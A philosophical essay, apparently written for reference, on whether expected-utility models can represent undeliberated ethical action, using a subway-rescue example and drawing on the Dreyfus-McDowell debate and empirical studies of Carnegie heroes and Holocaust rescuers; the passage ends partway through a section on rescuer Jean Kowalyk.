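# Whether expected-utility models can represent immediate, non-deliberative ethical action

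## What an expected-utility model says about a choice

Expected-utility theory is the standard formal theory of choice under uncertainty. Economists, psychologists and philosophers use it to describe how people choose and to judge whether they chose well. In the theory, a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values to her of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Non-deliberative action is intentional action that a person does for a reason without first thinking about what to do. For example, people who pull a stranger out of a river often report that they went in without weighing anything. Whether the theory can represent such an act depends on what an expected-utility model contains and on what the theory's theorems establish.

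### Options, outcomes and the formula

A model of this kind begins with options, the acts that the modeller lists as open to the agent. Some of what matters lies outside the agent's control, and the modeller divides it into states of the world, exactly one of which will turn out to hold. An option and a state together fix an outcome. Two sets of numbers go on top: a probability for each state, and a utility for each outcome, which measures how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an option A is then

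EU(A) = p(S₁) × u(O₁) + p(S₂) × u(O₂) + … + p(Sₘ) × u(Oₘ)

where S₁ to Sₘ are the states and O₁ to Oₘ are the outcomes of A in each of them.

Thoma's *Decision Theory* applies the formula to someone deciding whether to leave home and sail the Caribbean for a year. The boat has a one-half chance of being seaworthy. A year of sailing has utility 200 without storm damage and 20 with it, while staying at home has utility 100 whether or not the boat is seaworthy. The expected utility of sailing is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which is higher than 100, so according to the theory, the person should sail.

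The formula does not require the agent to be selfish. Early utilitarians took utility to be pleasure, and Thoma points out that on this reading true altruism could never be rational. Later theorists who treat utility as a real quantity in the mind usually take it to measure strength of desire, whatever the desire is for. The statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, counts anything that may happen to the person as a consequence, and his examples include money, health, the well-being of others and the will of God. A model of a rescue can therefore include the stranger's survival in the rescuer's utilities, so the theory can still apply if heroes do not calculate their own advantage.

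### A man on the subway track

Suppose a man falls onto a subway track as a train comes in, and one bystander is near enough to reach him. If she jumps down, she saves him with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.1 the train kills them both. If she stays on the platform, he will certainly die. The utility is 1 if both live, 0 if both die, and an unknown x if she watches him die.

| | Enough time (0.9) | Too little time (0.1) | Expected utility |
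|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | both alive: 1 | both dead: 0 | 0.9 |
| Stay | watching him die: x | watching him die: x | x |

Jumping ranks higher exactly when x is below 0.9. (At 0.9 the two options tie.)

An observer who sees her jump, and assumes that she took the option she preferred, learns only that x is below 0.9. That range covers very different people. If x is 0.85, she would have stayed on the platform had the chance of success been 0.8. If x is 0.1, she would have jumped even at a chance of 0.2. If x is below 0, she would rather die with him than live on after watching, and the formula ranks jumping first however poor the odds. To narrow x down, the observer would need to know what she would do at other odds. For instance, if she would stay put at a success probability of 0.6, x lies between 0.6 and 0.9.

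The modeller also supplied the probability of 0.9, since the bystander had no stated odds. If the probability is also her own, p, her leap shows only that p is greater than x. This inequality does not determine either value, and it fits a pessimist who cannot bear to watch as well as an optimist who could. *Savage Revisited* (Shafer, 1986) describes a "constructive" understanding of such analyses, in which each is an argument by analogy. The analysis compares the decision to that of a gambler in a pure game of chance, and the comparison may or may not be convincing. Here the modeller has compared the bystander to a gambler who holds nine of ten tickets.

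### From preferences to numbers

Buchak remarks in *Decision Theory* that it is not clear that people can find their precise utilities by introspection. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to avoid this difficulty by deriving utilities from preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes preferring one option to another as, roughly, taking it to be more desirable or choice-worthy, so a preference is already a comparison. Von Neumann and Morgenstern placed four axioms on an agent's preferences among lotteries, which are options that yield each of several outcomes with a stated probability.

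Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, the axiom holds automatically, because the agent will end up doing something. But if a preference is a judgement, the agent may never have made one about some pairs of options, such as two more people learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty.

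Transitivity requires that if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she also ranks A at least as high as C. The usual defence is the "money pump" argument. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A will accept a series of swaps, pay for at least one of them, and end up with what she started with but less money.

The continuity axiom guarantees that x has a value. Suppose the bystander ranks watching the man die between both living and both dying. Continuity then requires that, for some probability x, she finds watching him die exactly as good as a gamble in which both live with probability x and both die otherwise. Someone who would refuse to risk a particular outcome at any odds violates the axiom.

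The independence axiom says that whatever two lotteries have in common must not affect how the bystander ranks them. Suppose the driver might brake in time, in which case both people live whether she jumps or stays. That possibility is the same for both options, so it should not affect which one she ranks higher.

Actual choices often break independence. In a problem like those the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953, a draw from 100 tickets decides the prize. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble that pays $2,400 on 66 tickets, $2,500 on 33 and nothing on the last one. But if those 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, many people prefer the gamble. The change affects only what the options share, so no assignment of utilities to the money prizes fits both choices.

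### What the theorems prove

A representation theorem shows that preferences which meet certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences among lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as she does. The function is unique except for its zero and the size of its unit, which can be changed, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. If we set both dead at 1 and both alive at 5, jumping comes to 4.6 and staying to 4x + 1, where x is still the value on the old scale, so the threshold is still x = 0.9. Because the zero and unit are arbitrary, we can't tell from two bystanders' utilities alone which of them cares more about the man on the track, and the same holds for any comparison between people.

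This theorem takes the probabilities as given, whereas Savage derived them from preferences. If an agent's preferences among acts meet his own longer list of axioms, those preferences alone yield a single probability function over states and a utility function over outcomes. The agent must have an enormous number of preferences, because Savage's acts include every possible assignment of outcomes to states. The bystander, for example, must have a preference about an act that leaves both people alive in every state, even one in which there is too little time to save anyone. Thoma considers the inclusion of acts that produce the same outcome in every state to be Savage's most controversial assumption.

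Both results show only that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if her preferences meet the axioms. Whether anyone's preferences do meet them is an empirical question, and the Allais choices are evidence against it. Thoma lists three assumptions a theorist needs to infer beliefs and desires from behaviour: the agent's choices mostly reflect her preferences, her preferences mostly follow the axioms, and the theorem's probabilities and utilities correspond to her actual beliefs and desires. The last is the hardest to justify, because the same preferences may admit another representation, and the theorem gives no reason to pick this one. A mentalistic interpretation has to justify it because it treats the probabilities and utilities as real states of mind, whereas a behavioural interpretation does not, because it uses them only to redescribe patterns of choice.

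The theorems also do not show that the agent calculates anything. Savage wrote about a "highly idealized" person and thought formal reasoning plays a smaller part in human decisions than one might wish.

The modeller also has some freedom in describing outcomes. Buchak takes an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him, and home to Rome because Rome bores him, but he prefers mountaineering to home because he does not want to be a coward. His preferences are circular unless the modeller treats "home when the alternative was the mountains" as a separate outcome. Similarly, in the subway case, watching a man die when one could have jumped is a different outcome from watching him die from behind a locked gate, and a sensible model gives the two different utilities. But if a modeller may always split outcomes in this way,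 no set of choices can violate the axioms, and the theory has no content. Most philosophers therefore want a limit. Broome would separate two outcomes only where it is rational to prefer one to the other, and James Dreier only where the agent has such a preference.

### Predicting, explaining and judging

How much of this matters depends on what the model is for. One purpose is to predict the act, and for that the numbers only have to fit the bystander's choices. An economist who has estimated her x from earlier choices, and who knows the odds as she sees them, can forecast whether she will jump.

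An x below 0.9 explains her leap only if x corresponds to something that moved her, such as how badly she wanted the man to live. She need not have calculated consciously. On Buchak's account, to act is to aim at taking the means to one's ends, and a person can do this without any thought of maximising. But the explanation is still thin because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges, expected-utility theory lacks the concepts to describe an agent's reasons for her preferences. A low x could come from compassion, fear of shame or a religious command, and the formula would be the same in each case.

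A third use of the model is to judge whether the act was rational. For Thoma, an act can meet the theory's standard even if the agent never used the theory to choose it. The standard could be sound and the theory still a poor guide, if people work out expected utilities badly and do better with rules of thumb. A bystander whose x is 0.3 acts rationally in jumping at odds of 0.9, even if she did no arithmetic. But unless we know her desires from some other source, we would need to see several choices to find her inconsistent, because any single choice fits some value of x.

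### The argument against the models

The case against using such a model for the rescuer is short:

1. Expected-utility models represent an act as the result of comparing options.
2. Immediate ethical action involves no such comparison.
3. So expected-utility models misrepresent immediate ethical action.

The theory's own texts give the first premise good support. For Savage, facing a decision means that "one of two or more acts is to be chosen". With only one option, there would be nothing to maximise over. The premise also holds for a version of the theory that does not construct probability and utility out of preference. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* bases such a version on dominance, which is also a comparison between acts: one act dominates another when it is at least as good in every state and better in some.

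The words "the result of" make a stronger claim than any of this. The ranking of jumping above staying is a relation between two options, and a modeller may assert it of a bystander to whom staying never occurred. But no representation theorem establishes that she jumped *because* she compared them, which is a claim about what went on in her. The second premise is also about her and needs evidence from outside decision theory. That evidence must rule out more than conscious thought, since she might weigh options, in the sense of comparing the considerations for and against two or more of them, without noticing. The argument is valid only if "comparison" has the same meaning in both premises. Its conclusion damages some uses of the model more than others, since a false account of how she came to jump undermines an explanation but may not matter to a forecaster.

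Defenders of the models can deny (2) and hold that the rescuer did compare her options, but too quickly to report it or without being aware of it. They can deny (1) and hold that the ranking describes a pattern in her choices, not how she came to make them. Or they can compare dispositions instead of acts. A standing disposition to help without stopping to think may rank highest among the dispositions a person could have.

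## What it means to act without deliberating

Premise (2) of that argument is about acts that people perform for a reason without deliberating first. *Practical Deliberation is Normative* defines deliberation as a conscious and voluntary activity aimed at making up one's mind. Deliberation is practical when the question is what to do. According to Kapitan's *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, a person who deliberates also assumes that two or more courses of action are open to her. So if the bystander on the platform deliberated, she assumed she could stay there.

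### Reflexes, habits and other neighbours

The bystander blinks at the rush of air as the train comes in. That is a reflex, and she would blink even if she knew that a glass screen stood between her and the train. But her jump depends on what she believes and wants. She would not jump if she saw that the figure on the track was a shop dummy.

Some accidents also depend on beliefs and desires. The philosopher Bill Brewer discusses an exhausted climber who wants to be rid of her partner's weight on the rope. She realises that letting go would achieve this, and the thought unnerves her so much that her grip loosens and he falls. Her belief and desire caused the fall and gave her a reason to let go, but she did not let go for that reason. The jump counts as non-deliberative action only if the bystander jumps in order to save the man.

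Acting without deliberating differs from mere habit in having a purpose. Atheist Ethicist (2018), a personal blog on moral philosophy, gives the example of someone who walks into a dark room and turns on the light so that he can see. He doesn't deliberate, but he has a reason. If he flicks the same switch during a power cut he knows about, he is acting out of habit, without that reason.

Impulse is harder to separate, because many impulsive acts are also intentional and undeliberated. The RSA's *The Embodiment of Life* (2011) recounts how Gandhi lost a sandal from a moving train. He had no time to retrieve it, so he immediately took off the other and threw it down so that whoever found the first would have a pair. If he had thrown the second sandal out of annoyance at losing the first, he would have made the same movement just as quickly, but he would have been acting on impulse. He actually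 threw it out of a concern for other people that he had before the train left and kept afterwards.

Speed is a poor test of whether someone deliberated. A bystander who considers whether to jump or pull the alarm has deliberated, even if they settle on jumping half a second later. Someone can also sit up all night with a sick neighbour without deliberating, if they never consider going home.

A person can reason unconsciously and still act without deliberating. Suppose two bystanders jump, and both report that they thought only of the man. An unnoticed process in the first bystander compared jumping with staying, while no comparison took place in the second. Neither deliberated, since neither did any voluntary thinking, but only the second fits premise (2). We can't distinguish the two cases from the bystanders' reports alone.

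### Acting for a reason without deliberating

Some philosophers would object that an act without deliberation behind it is not done for a reason at all. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder reply with a regress argument, which they also set out in their book *In Praise of Desire*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Deliberating is something that people do voluntarily.
2. People do voluntary things for reasons.
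3. Suppose that a person does something for a reason only if she has first deliberated about doing it.
4. Then before she can deliberate for a reason, she must deliberate about whether to deliberate, and before that she must deliberate about whether to do *that*, without end.
5. Nobody gets through an endless series of deliberations, yet people do deliberate for reasons.
6. So the supposition in (3) is false.

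Atheist Ethicist summarises the evidence for (1). A person can choose whether to deliberate, an employer can order her to think a proposal through, and alcohol impairs her deliberation as it impairs her driving. The point about alcohol is weak because alcohol also slows reflexes, but the other two are convincing. The argument needs only some cases of deliberating for a reason, such as sitting down to think about a job offer because the deadline is tomorrow, so it still works even if one doubts (2) because people sometimes hum or fidget for no reason.

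Moving the deliberation to an earlier time does not save the link between reasons and deliberation. The bystander may have decided years ago, at a first-aid course, that she would always help, and her jump may inherit its reason from that decision. But she made that decision for reasons too, so it would need an earlier deliberation behind it, and her first deliberation, at some point in childhood, had none before it. Placing the deliberation at the same moment as the act also fails, because she would then have to carry out endlessly many deliberations at once.

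A subtler proposal is that she acts for a reason if she *could* have deliberated her way to the act. An endless series of deliberations looks less absurd if they are merely possible, since nobody has to perform them. However, the possible deliberation would also have to be a response to reasons, which is what the proposal is meant to explain, and it can explain this only by appealing to another possible deliberation. The proposal also gives the wrong answer in some cases. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn protects his friend Jim from slave-catchers even though Huck judges that he ought to turn Jim in. More thinking of the kind Huck was used to would have led him to give Jim up, but it doesn't follow that he protected Jim for no reason.

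The opponent could instead say that only deliberation needs no prior deliberation. She would then have to explain why jumping onto a track cannot also be exempt.

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard defends a weaker requirement, which faces a similar problem. She holds that a person acts for a reason only if they recognise some consideration as a reason and this recognition moves them. McAninch (2014), in *Acting for a Reason and Following a Principle*, calls this the guidance condition. A man conditioned to put a coin in a pencil sharpener whenever he wants a drink could be conditioned to use a vending machine instead. He would then do the correct thing, but Korsgaard thinks he would be no more rational. Peter Railton replies that the man's recognition of a reason could also be a product of conditioning. If ruling that out requires a further act of recognition, the regress starts again.

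Korsgaard tries to avoid the regress by appealing to principles that a person follows whenever she acts at all, such as taking the means to her ends. McAninch replies that if following such a principle requires recognising it as a reason, the regress continues. If it doesn't, a person can be guided without that recognition, so there was no need to demand it of ordinary acts. He concludes that we should drop the guidance condition. The bystander can then jump because the man will otherwise die, without also judging that the man's danger is a reason to jump.

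The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *In Praise of Desire* calls the regress argument "somewhat inconclusive", because regress arguments are hard to make conclusive and the opponent has defences left. Even so, each of the defences above either requires an endless series or allows at least one undeliberated act to be done for a reason. That one act might be the act of starting to deliberate, so to extend the result to rescues, Arpaly and Schroeder add that deliberating is a typical case of action, which leaves no ground for thinking that other actions work differently. Candace Vogler's view of practical reason, as presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, supports the same conclusion. She holds that whether an act is rational does not depend on the thinking that led up to it, and that we find the reasons in the structure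 of the act. The bystander, for example, climbs down in order to reach the man, and reaches him in order to pull him clear.

So people can act for reasons without deliberating, but the regress argument does not show that the bystander weighed nothing. On Arpaly and Schroeder's account, people act for reasons through processes that are neither deliberate nor voluntary, and such a process could still compare two options. A defender of expected-utility models can accept the whole regress argument but deny premise (2).

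### From following rules to responding at once

An account in which undeliberated action involves no comparison would give premise (2) stronger support. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1991) offer one in *Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise*. They begin with how people learn to drive and to play chess, and they divide this learning into five stages.

| Stage | The driver | The chess player |
|---|---|---|
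| Novice | shifts gear at a fixed speed | trades pieces whenever the point values favour it |
| Advanced beginner | shifts up when the engine sounds as if it is racing | follows maxims such as attacking a weakened king's side |
| Competence | works out that he is going too fast for the bend, then chooses how to slow down | chooses a plan and ignores whatever does not bear on it |
| Proficiency | senses that he is going too fast, then chooses how to slow down | sees at once that he should attack, then calculates how |
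| Expertise | lifts his foot off the accelerator without choosing to | sees the best move |

The competent performer has too much to take in, so he picks a goal and attends only to what matters for it. Nobody can give him rules for picking goals. He tries one, feels elated or shaken by the result, and after many such experiences he immediately sees the right goal. He is then proficient, but he still has to decide how to reach the goal. With more practice he distinguishes more kinds of situation, until each kind prompts a single response. At that point he is an expert and acts "without calculating and comparing alternatives". Premise (2) is the claim that ethical action works this way.

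Their experimental evidence comes from chess. Julio Kaplan, an international master, played games at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding numbers he heard at about one per second. He more than held his own, which is good evidence that strong chess doesn't need conscious analysis, at least for one player. But the addition occupied only Kaplan's conscious thinking, so he may still have compared moves without noticing.

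Dreyfus and Dreyfus argue that if their model is correct, and insofar as ethical conduct is a kind of expertise, it should develop in the same way. For example, a child who has learned never to lie tells a killer where her friend is hiding. She regrets it and adopts a new maxim that allows lying when the truth would seriously hurt someone. That maxim also fails her, and with enough experience she tells the truth or lies as the situation requires, without consulting any rule. The Dreyfuses think that most everyday ethical conduct is already like this. They take examples from Maurice Mandelbaum, who in 1955 described seeing a child in danger and catching hold of his hand, and wrote that in such cases the situation seems to extort the act from us. Mandelbaum then turned to deliberate action and moral judgement, as most philosophers have done, which the Dreyfuses think was a mistake. However,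 they base their claim about "most" conduct on descriptions of experience, not on a count of cases.

The comparison with chess is weak because a chess player learns from winning and losing, and ethics has no such score. The Dreyfuses answer that expert conduct is whatever recognized ethical experts do and approve of, and they admit that this is circular. They deny that the circle is vicious, but a community that approves of the wrong things would train its members to do those things fluently.

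The model's other weakness matters more for rescues. Expertise comes from long practice with similar situations, and the Dreyfuses say that an expert in a wholly new situation has no intuition about it and must fall back on principles, as a beginner does. Hardly anyone has practised pulling people off subway tracks, so the model fits the friend who always notices when someone is upset better than it fits the bystander, unless what the bystander learned from small acts of help carries over to a large one.

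### Mencius's child at the well

In *Ethical Know-How*, the neurobiologist Francisco Varela built on the Dreyfuses' account and proposed how such learning might carry over. He distinguishes immediate coping from deliberate judgement. *Ethical Know-How and the Ethical World* (Heijmeskamp, 2017) repeats two of his examples of coping, in which we go to help someone who has fallen badly in the street, or change the subject with a joke when a friend becomes embarrassed. An observer could give a good reason for helping, but that reason would not describe what went on in the helper. Varela thinks that people handle far more situations this way than by explicit deliberation, and that a wise person is, as a first approximation, one who knows what is good and spontaneously does it.

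Varela turns to Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BC, for the source of this spontaneity. In the best-known passage of the *Mencius*, someone suddenly sees a child about to fall into a well. Mencius claims that anyone would feel alarm and compassion, and not out of a wish to win the parents' favour or a good name among the neighbours. The suddenness matters because it leaves no time to work out what one might gain. But Mencius doesn't say that everyone would run to the well, and he treats the feeling as the beginning of a virtue that people still have to cultivate.

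Gallagher (2024), in *An Adventure in Ethics*, describes three parts of this cultivation as Varela understands it. The first is attention, both to the situation and to one's own inclinations. The second is extension, in which a person understands a new case by analogy with a familiar one. The third is an intelligent awareness that differs from an automatic response. Extension is the part that could help with rare emergencies. A woman who has often steadied people on icy steps may see the man on the track as someone in the same kind of trouble. This is a plausible account of how she might come to jump, though Varela's examples don't show that rescuers actually learn this way.

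According to Gallagher, Varela corrects three faults in Hubert Dreyfus's view. First, Dreyfus treats skilled action as mindless and leaves little room for deliberation. Varela also keeps his distance from deliberation, but he treats skilled action as mindful. Second, Dreyfus says little about how people learn from one another. Varela makes the ethical expert a full participant in a community, although he doesn't develop the idea far. Third, Dreyfus has no account of the good. Aristotle separated practical wisdom from cleverness, which a criminal can have, but a pickpocket could become an expert through Dreyfus's five stages of skill. Varela takes his account of the good from Buddhism, which identifies it with compassion and the relief of suffering.

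The first complaint is only partly fair to the 1991 paper, in which Dreyfus and Dreyfus warn against denying deliberation an important place. Their expert looks for more information when two responses seem equally compelling. Even when one response seems obvious, a wise expert retraces how she came to see the situation as she does and talks to people who see it differently. The third complaint is harder to answer. Gallagher accepts that a description of how people act does not establish how they ought to act, which is why Varela had to look outside his own theory of cognition for an idea of the good.

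Gallagher also thinks Varela should have given deliberation a larger role. People deliberate together about rules, training and institutions, and these shape what individuals later do without thinking. A transit authority might debate whether to train passengers to jump down or to press the emergency stop. If the bystander then reaches for the stop without thinking, she is relying on a comparison of the two options that other people made years earlier.

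### Does the rescuer act on a reason she understands?

The philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John McDowell agreed that a practically wise person sees what a situation requires and responds at once. They disagreed about whether her perception involves concepts. *Two Forms of Deliberation* sets out their dispute and sides with McDowell.

Dreyfus holds that skilled action at its best is non-conceptual. When people step into a lift, they move to a suitable distance from the other passengers, something they learned by imitation and trial and error, without rules. He thinks the lift draws the movement out of them, much as a door draws someone to walk through it. In his terms, they act in a "space of motivations", where things attract and repel, rather than in a space of reasons. His main evidence is that attention disrupts skill, as when an athlete throws worse once she starts to think about how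 her hand throws the ball.

McDowell holds that concepts shape even an immediate response. For the bystander, to see the man's danger as requiring her to jump is to have a reason to jump, and she is aware of what she is doing. Following Aristotle, McDowell also says that such acts involve choice and deliberation, by which he means that she chooses the jump as what acting well amounts to here and now, not that she stops to think. McDowell's wise person, like Dreyfus's, need not deliberate in the sense of voluntarily thinking in order to settle what to do.

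*Two Forms of Deliberation* makes two objections to Dreyfus. First, the evidence about athletes shows that reflection sometimes interferes with skill, but not that concepts and self-awareness are absent whenever skill runs smoothly. Second, if reasons cannot influence a person's trained responses, it is hard to see how she could examine them or be responsible for them. In the 1991 paper, the Dreyfuses accepted the unusual view that a person may be responsible for an act she did not intend.

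Their most striking case is the basketball player Larry Bird, who said that he had sometimes passed the ball and realised it only a moment later. If rescues were like that, it would be doubtful that they were intentional, and they would fall outside the definition of non-deliberative action. But a bystander climbing down to the track could normally say, if asked, that she was getting the man out of the way of the train. Dreyfus could reply that she puts this into words only when asked. Even so, her movements change with what she knows about the man and the train, which is easier to explain if she understood what she was doing all along.

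The two views create different problems for a modeller trying to explain her jump. If Dreyfus is right, she was not acting on reasons, so it is unclear what the model's probabilities and utilities could describe in her. If McDowell is right, she had a reason, but it did not have to outweigh the danger to herself. He thinks that for a virtuous person the considerations against such an act are silenced, meaning that they are not reasons at all in that situation. A model that subtracts the risk to her life from the value of saving the man would then include a consideration that played no part in why she jumped.

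## What rescuers report, and what "I had no choice" can mean

When researchers ask people who risked their lives for others how they came to do it, many answer that they didn't think about it, or that they had no choice. These answers are the most direct evidence for premise (2), the claim that immediate ethical action involves no comparison of options.

### Fifty-one Carnegie heroes

The Carnegie Hero Fund Commission gives medals to civilians in the United States and Canada who voluntarily take extraordinary risks with their own lives to save someone whose safety is not their responsibility. Rand and Epstein (2014), in *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought*, listed the medallists from December 1998 to June 2012 and searched news sources for interviews with them. They found 51 statements in which a medallist described deciding to help, and they cut most of the detail about the rescue.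 Christine Marty, for example, a 21-year-old student who rescued a 69-year-old from a car in a flash flood, said, "I'm thankful I was able to act and not think about it."

For comparison, Rand and Epstein took 50 statements from an earlier experiment. Half described a time when following intuition had turned out well, and the other half a time when careful reasoning had. They then recruited 312 people online to rate statements from 1 ("Intuitive/Fast") to 7 ("Reasoned/Slow"). They also used software to find statements with words about inhibition, because many psychologists think deliberation works by restraining automatic responses.

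| Statements | Number | Mean rating | Most common rating | Share with inhibitory words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie medallists | 51 | 2.61 | 1 (46.5% of ratings) | 13.5% |
| Intuitive comparison | 25 | 2.84 | 1 (40.0%) | 8.0% |
| Deliberative comparison | 25 | 6.23 | 7 (64.3%) | 40.0% |

The medallists' statements did not differ significantly from the intuitive ones on either measure, but differed clearly from the deliberative ones. Rand and Epstein had picked comparison statements that showed one style or the other especially clearly. This choice exaggerates the contrast with deliberation but makes the match with intuition more impressive.

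Rand and Epstein also tested whether the medallists simply had no time to think. They asked another 106 people to read descriptions of the emergencies and estimate how long each rescuer had before it was too late. In 36 of the 51 cases, the median estimate was at least a minute. The statements from those cases were still rated far more intuitive than the deliberative statements, and across all the cases estimated time was not significantly related to the ratings. But the estimates were based on written summaries, and someone looking at a burning car may not know that she has a minute.

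The rating scale also doesn't separate deciding quickly from deciding without weighing options. The instructions described intuitive decisions as fast and effortless, and deliberative ones as slow and as "carefully weighing options". A rescuer who compared two options in half a second would fit neither description, and raters would probably put her near the intuitive end. The ratings are therefore good evidence that medallists describe acting without deliberation, but weaker evidence that they didn't compare options at all. Experiments that put people under time pressure can test for a fast comparison more directly.

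One medallist, Kermit Kubitz, did think of the danger. He saw a man stab a 15-year-old girl in a bakery, intervened at once and was stabbed in the ribs. He recalled thinking that he had to get the man out of the door and that the man could kill him too. He did not mention any thought of leaving. His statement is consistent with McDowell's view of virtuous people, on which Kubitz could notice the danger without its counting as a reason to stay back. It is also consistent with what a defender of expected-utility models would say, which is that the danger did count but was outweighed.

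Rand and Epstein acknowledge that the medallists who gave interviews may be unusual, that strong emotion may have distorted their memories, and that their descriptions may not match what went on in their minds. Even an honest rescuer may be wrong in saying "I didn't think", because a brief hesitation may leave no memory.

How rescuers describe their actions can also depend on their audience. *Situational awareness and situational heroism*, a study of testimonies from the 2019 London Bridge terror attack, describes a man named Gallant, who fought the attacker and later applied to a parole board for early release. He told the board that his act had been "more instinctive and selfless" than his earlier violent crime. That may well be true, but he had a strong reason to describe it that way. Another man who intervened, Frost, said that he had taught himself to override his fear when someone else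 was in need, so his speed on the day was partly the result of deliberate effort years before.

### Monroe's case against rational choice

The political psychologist Kristen Monroe drew a stronger conclusion from her own interviews. When she began studying altruists in 1988, she was a rational-choice theorist who explained behaviour as the pursuit of self-interest. According to UCI News' *Of human bonds*, she then looked for people the theory could not easily explain, and interviewed Carnegie medallists and people who had rescued Jews from the Nazis. One rescuer told her, "There are things in this life you have to do and you do them."

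*The Hand of Compassion* (Monroe, 2004) profiles five people who rescued Jews, including a Polish student who hid eighteen Jews in the home of the German major she kept house for, and a Danish policeman who helped rescue most of his country's Jews. Monroe thinks identity explains what they did better than religion or reasoning does. In her view, how they saw themselves in relation to other people made turning Jews away "literally unimaginable." One rescuer told her that "the hand of compassion was faster than the calculus of reason."

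Monroe argues, in part, that the rescuers were not serving their own interests. *Past the Whirlpool of Selfishness*, a review of her earlier book *The Heart of Altruism*, reports that they did not expect material rewards, future favours, praise, or relief from guilt. This counts against theories that assume people are selfish, but expected-utility theory does not assume that.

Her other claim, that identity left the rescuers only one thing they could do, is more damaging to the models because it would mean they had no options to rank. But Monroe also told UCI News that rescuers felt it would be hard to live with themselves if they didn't do certain things. A modeller would treat this as a disutility of refusing, like the bystander's x for watching the man die. If rescuers had that disutility in mind when they acted, they could imagine refusing. But they may have recognised it only later,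 when an interviewer asked them to explain themselves.

Five people also cannot represent all rescuers. In a review of *The Hand of Compassion*, Glass (2005) notes that Monroe's rescuers rarely spoke of anger at the Germans, whereas he found that rage and revenge were the main motives in the accounts of Jewish resisters and rescuers.

### A larger study of rescuers

*The Altruistic Personality* (Oliner and Oliner, 1988) compared rescuers with bystanders in a six-year study. First Things' *Remembering the Rescuers* reports interviews with 406 rescuers, 126 non-rescuers and 150 Jewish survivors. Rescuers showed more empathy and a stronger sense of connection to others. The Oliners could tell rescuers from non-rescuers 70% of the time by whether a person extended moral concern widely or narrowly. But rescuers made up 76% of these two groups, so guessing "rescuer" every time would be right slightly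 more often. The 70% is informative only if the test worked well for both groups.

Even a perfect test of character would not show how character leads to action. A woman with wide moral concern might compare hiding a family with refusing and give their lives great weight, or she might take them in without comparing anything.

The choice of rescuers also affects what the Oliners' study can show about motives. About 95% of the rescuers in their data had recognition from Yad Vashem, the Holocaust memorial in Jerusalem. *The Lessons of Holocaust Rescue for Teaching the Psychology of Altruism* (Jazwinski and Hill, 1999) explains that Yad Vashem requires that a rescuer gained nothing from the rescue and that at least one Jew survived because of it. A sample drawn from its list will therefore include few rescuers who wanted payment and none whose efforts all failed. Yad Vashem's *A Glimmer of Light*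 reports a study that started from survivors instead, 309 Jews who had lived in hiding or passed as Christians. They mentioned 565 Christian rescuers, more than 80% of whom had helped without expecting any concrete reward. These accounts make it less likely that the selflessness in the Oliners' data is only a product of the award's rules.

### The importance of being asked

Federico Varese and Meir Yaish thought that research on rescuers had paid too much attention to motives and too little to opportunity. In *The importance of being asked* (2000), they re-analysed data on rescuers and non-rescuers and found that a direct request made help much more likely. Their working paper on the same question, *Altruism*, describes two problems that a willing person faced. She might not know how to find someone who needed hiding, or whether the person at her door was genuine. A direct request solved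 the first problem. Helping only people she knew, or people sent by someone she trusted, solved the second.

The sociologist Clemens Kroneberg later analysed the same data, which cover 346 recognised rescuers and 164 other people. His *第二次世界大戦におけるユダヤ人の救出（2）*, a Japanese translation of part of his German book on the explanation of social action, reports that help followed in 246 of 302 cases with a request (81%) and in 115 of 203 without one (57%). The researchers deliberately sought out rescuers, so these rates don't describe occupied Europe as a whole, where rescue was very rare. But the gap between them is large, and it depended on who asked. Compared with no request, a request from a friend, relative, priest or other trusted person raised the odds of help about sixfold, while one from a stranger or mere acquaintance raised them by a factor of 1.8.

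Being asked may not fully explain why people helped. Varese and Yaish found that few people refused when asked, and they infer that rescuers had signalled their willingness beforehand, so Jews knew whom to approach. Part of the gap would then reflect good guesses about who would say yes.

For a rational-choice theorist, these findings explain rescue without appealing to a special identity. Many people might have helped if asked, and a trusted request made help more likely to succeed. Monroe's interviews contain a possible answer. A Dutch woman kept a hiding place in her home throughout the war and knew that her cousin was hiding from the Germans, but never thought of offering it to him. She had the opportunity and the information to help, and Monroe attributes her failure to do so to the way she saw herself in relation to others. Varese and Yaish could reply that perhaps nobody had asked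 her.

The data do not fit a simple version of Monroe's view either. Kroneberg used a questionnaire measure of how strongly people felt for others and felt responsible for them. People with high scores were more likely to help, but some did not, and some people with low scores did. Interviewers gave the questionnaire decades after the war, so having rescued someone may have affected the answers.

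Kroneberg found that when nobody asked them for help, people tended to help more if they had money, a larger home or fewer neighbours, or belonged to the resistance. When a trusted person asked, none of these made a detectable difference. Kroneberg takes this as a sign that such a request can trigger help without any calculation, whereas people who must take the initiative consider what they stand to lose. Kroneberg, Yaish and Stocké (2010) similarly argue in *Norms and rationality in electoral participation and in the rescue of Jews* that people with strong feelings of social responsibility disregarded the risks.

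This is better evidence for premise (2) than the interviews alone, because it does not rely on what rescuers remember about their own thinking. However, someone who calculates every time can also help regardless of how difficult or dangerous it is. A bystander whose x is below 0 will jump at any odds, and a woman who cares enough about a fugitive will likewise take him in whether she has three rooms or ten. The statistical evidence is also limited, because Kroneberg had only 96 cases with a trusted request for this comparison, and most people in that situation helped, so he had few refusals to analyze.

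### Opening the door and building the wall

Varese and Yaish (2005), in *Resolute heroes*, describe Jean Kowalyk, a seamstress in a Ukrainian village. Solomon Berger, a Jewish doctor her family knew, knocked at her door, put his arms around her legs and begged for help. She let him in and hid him and several others behind a false wall until the end of the war.

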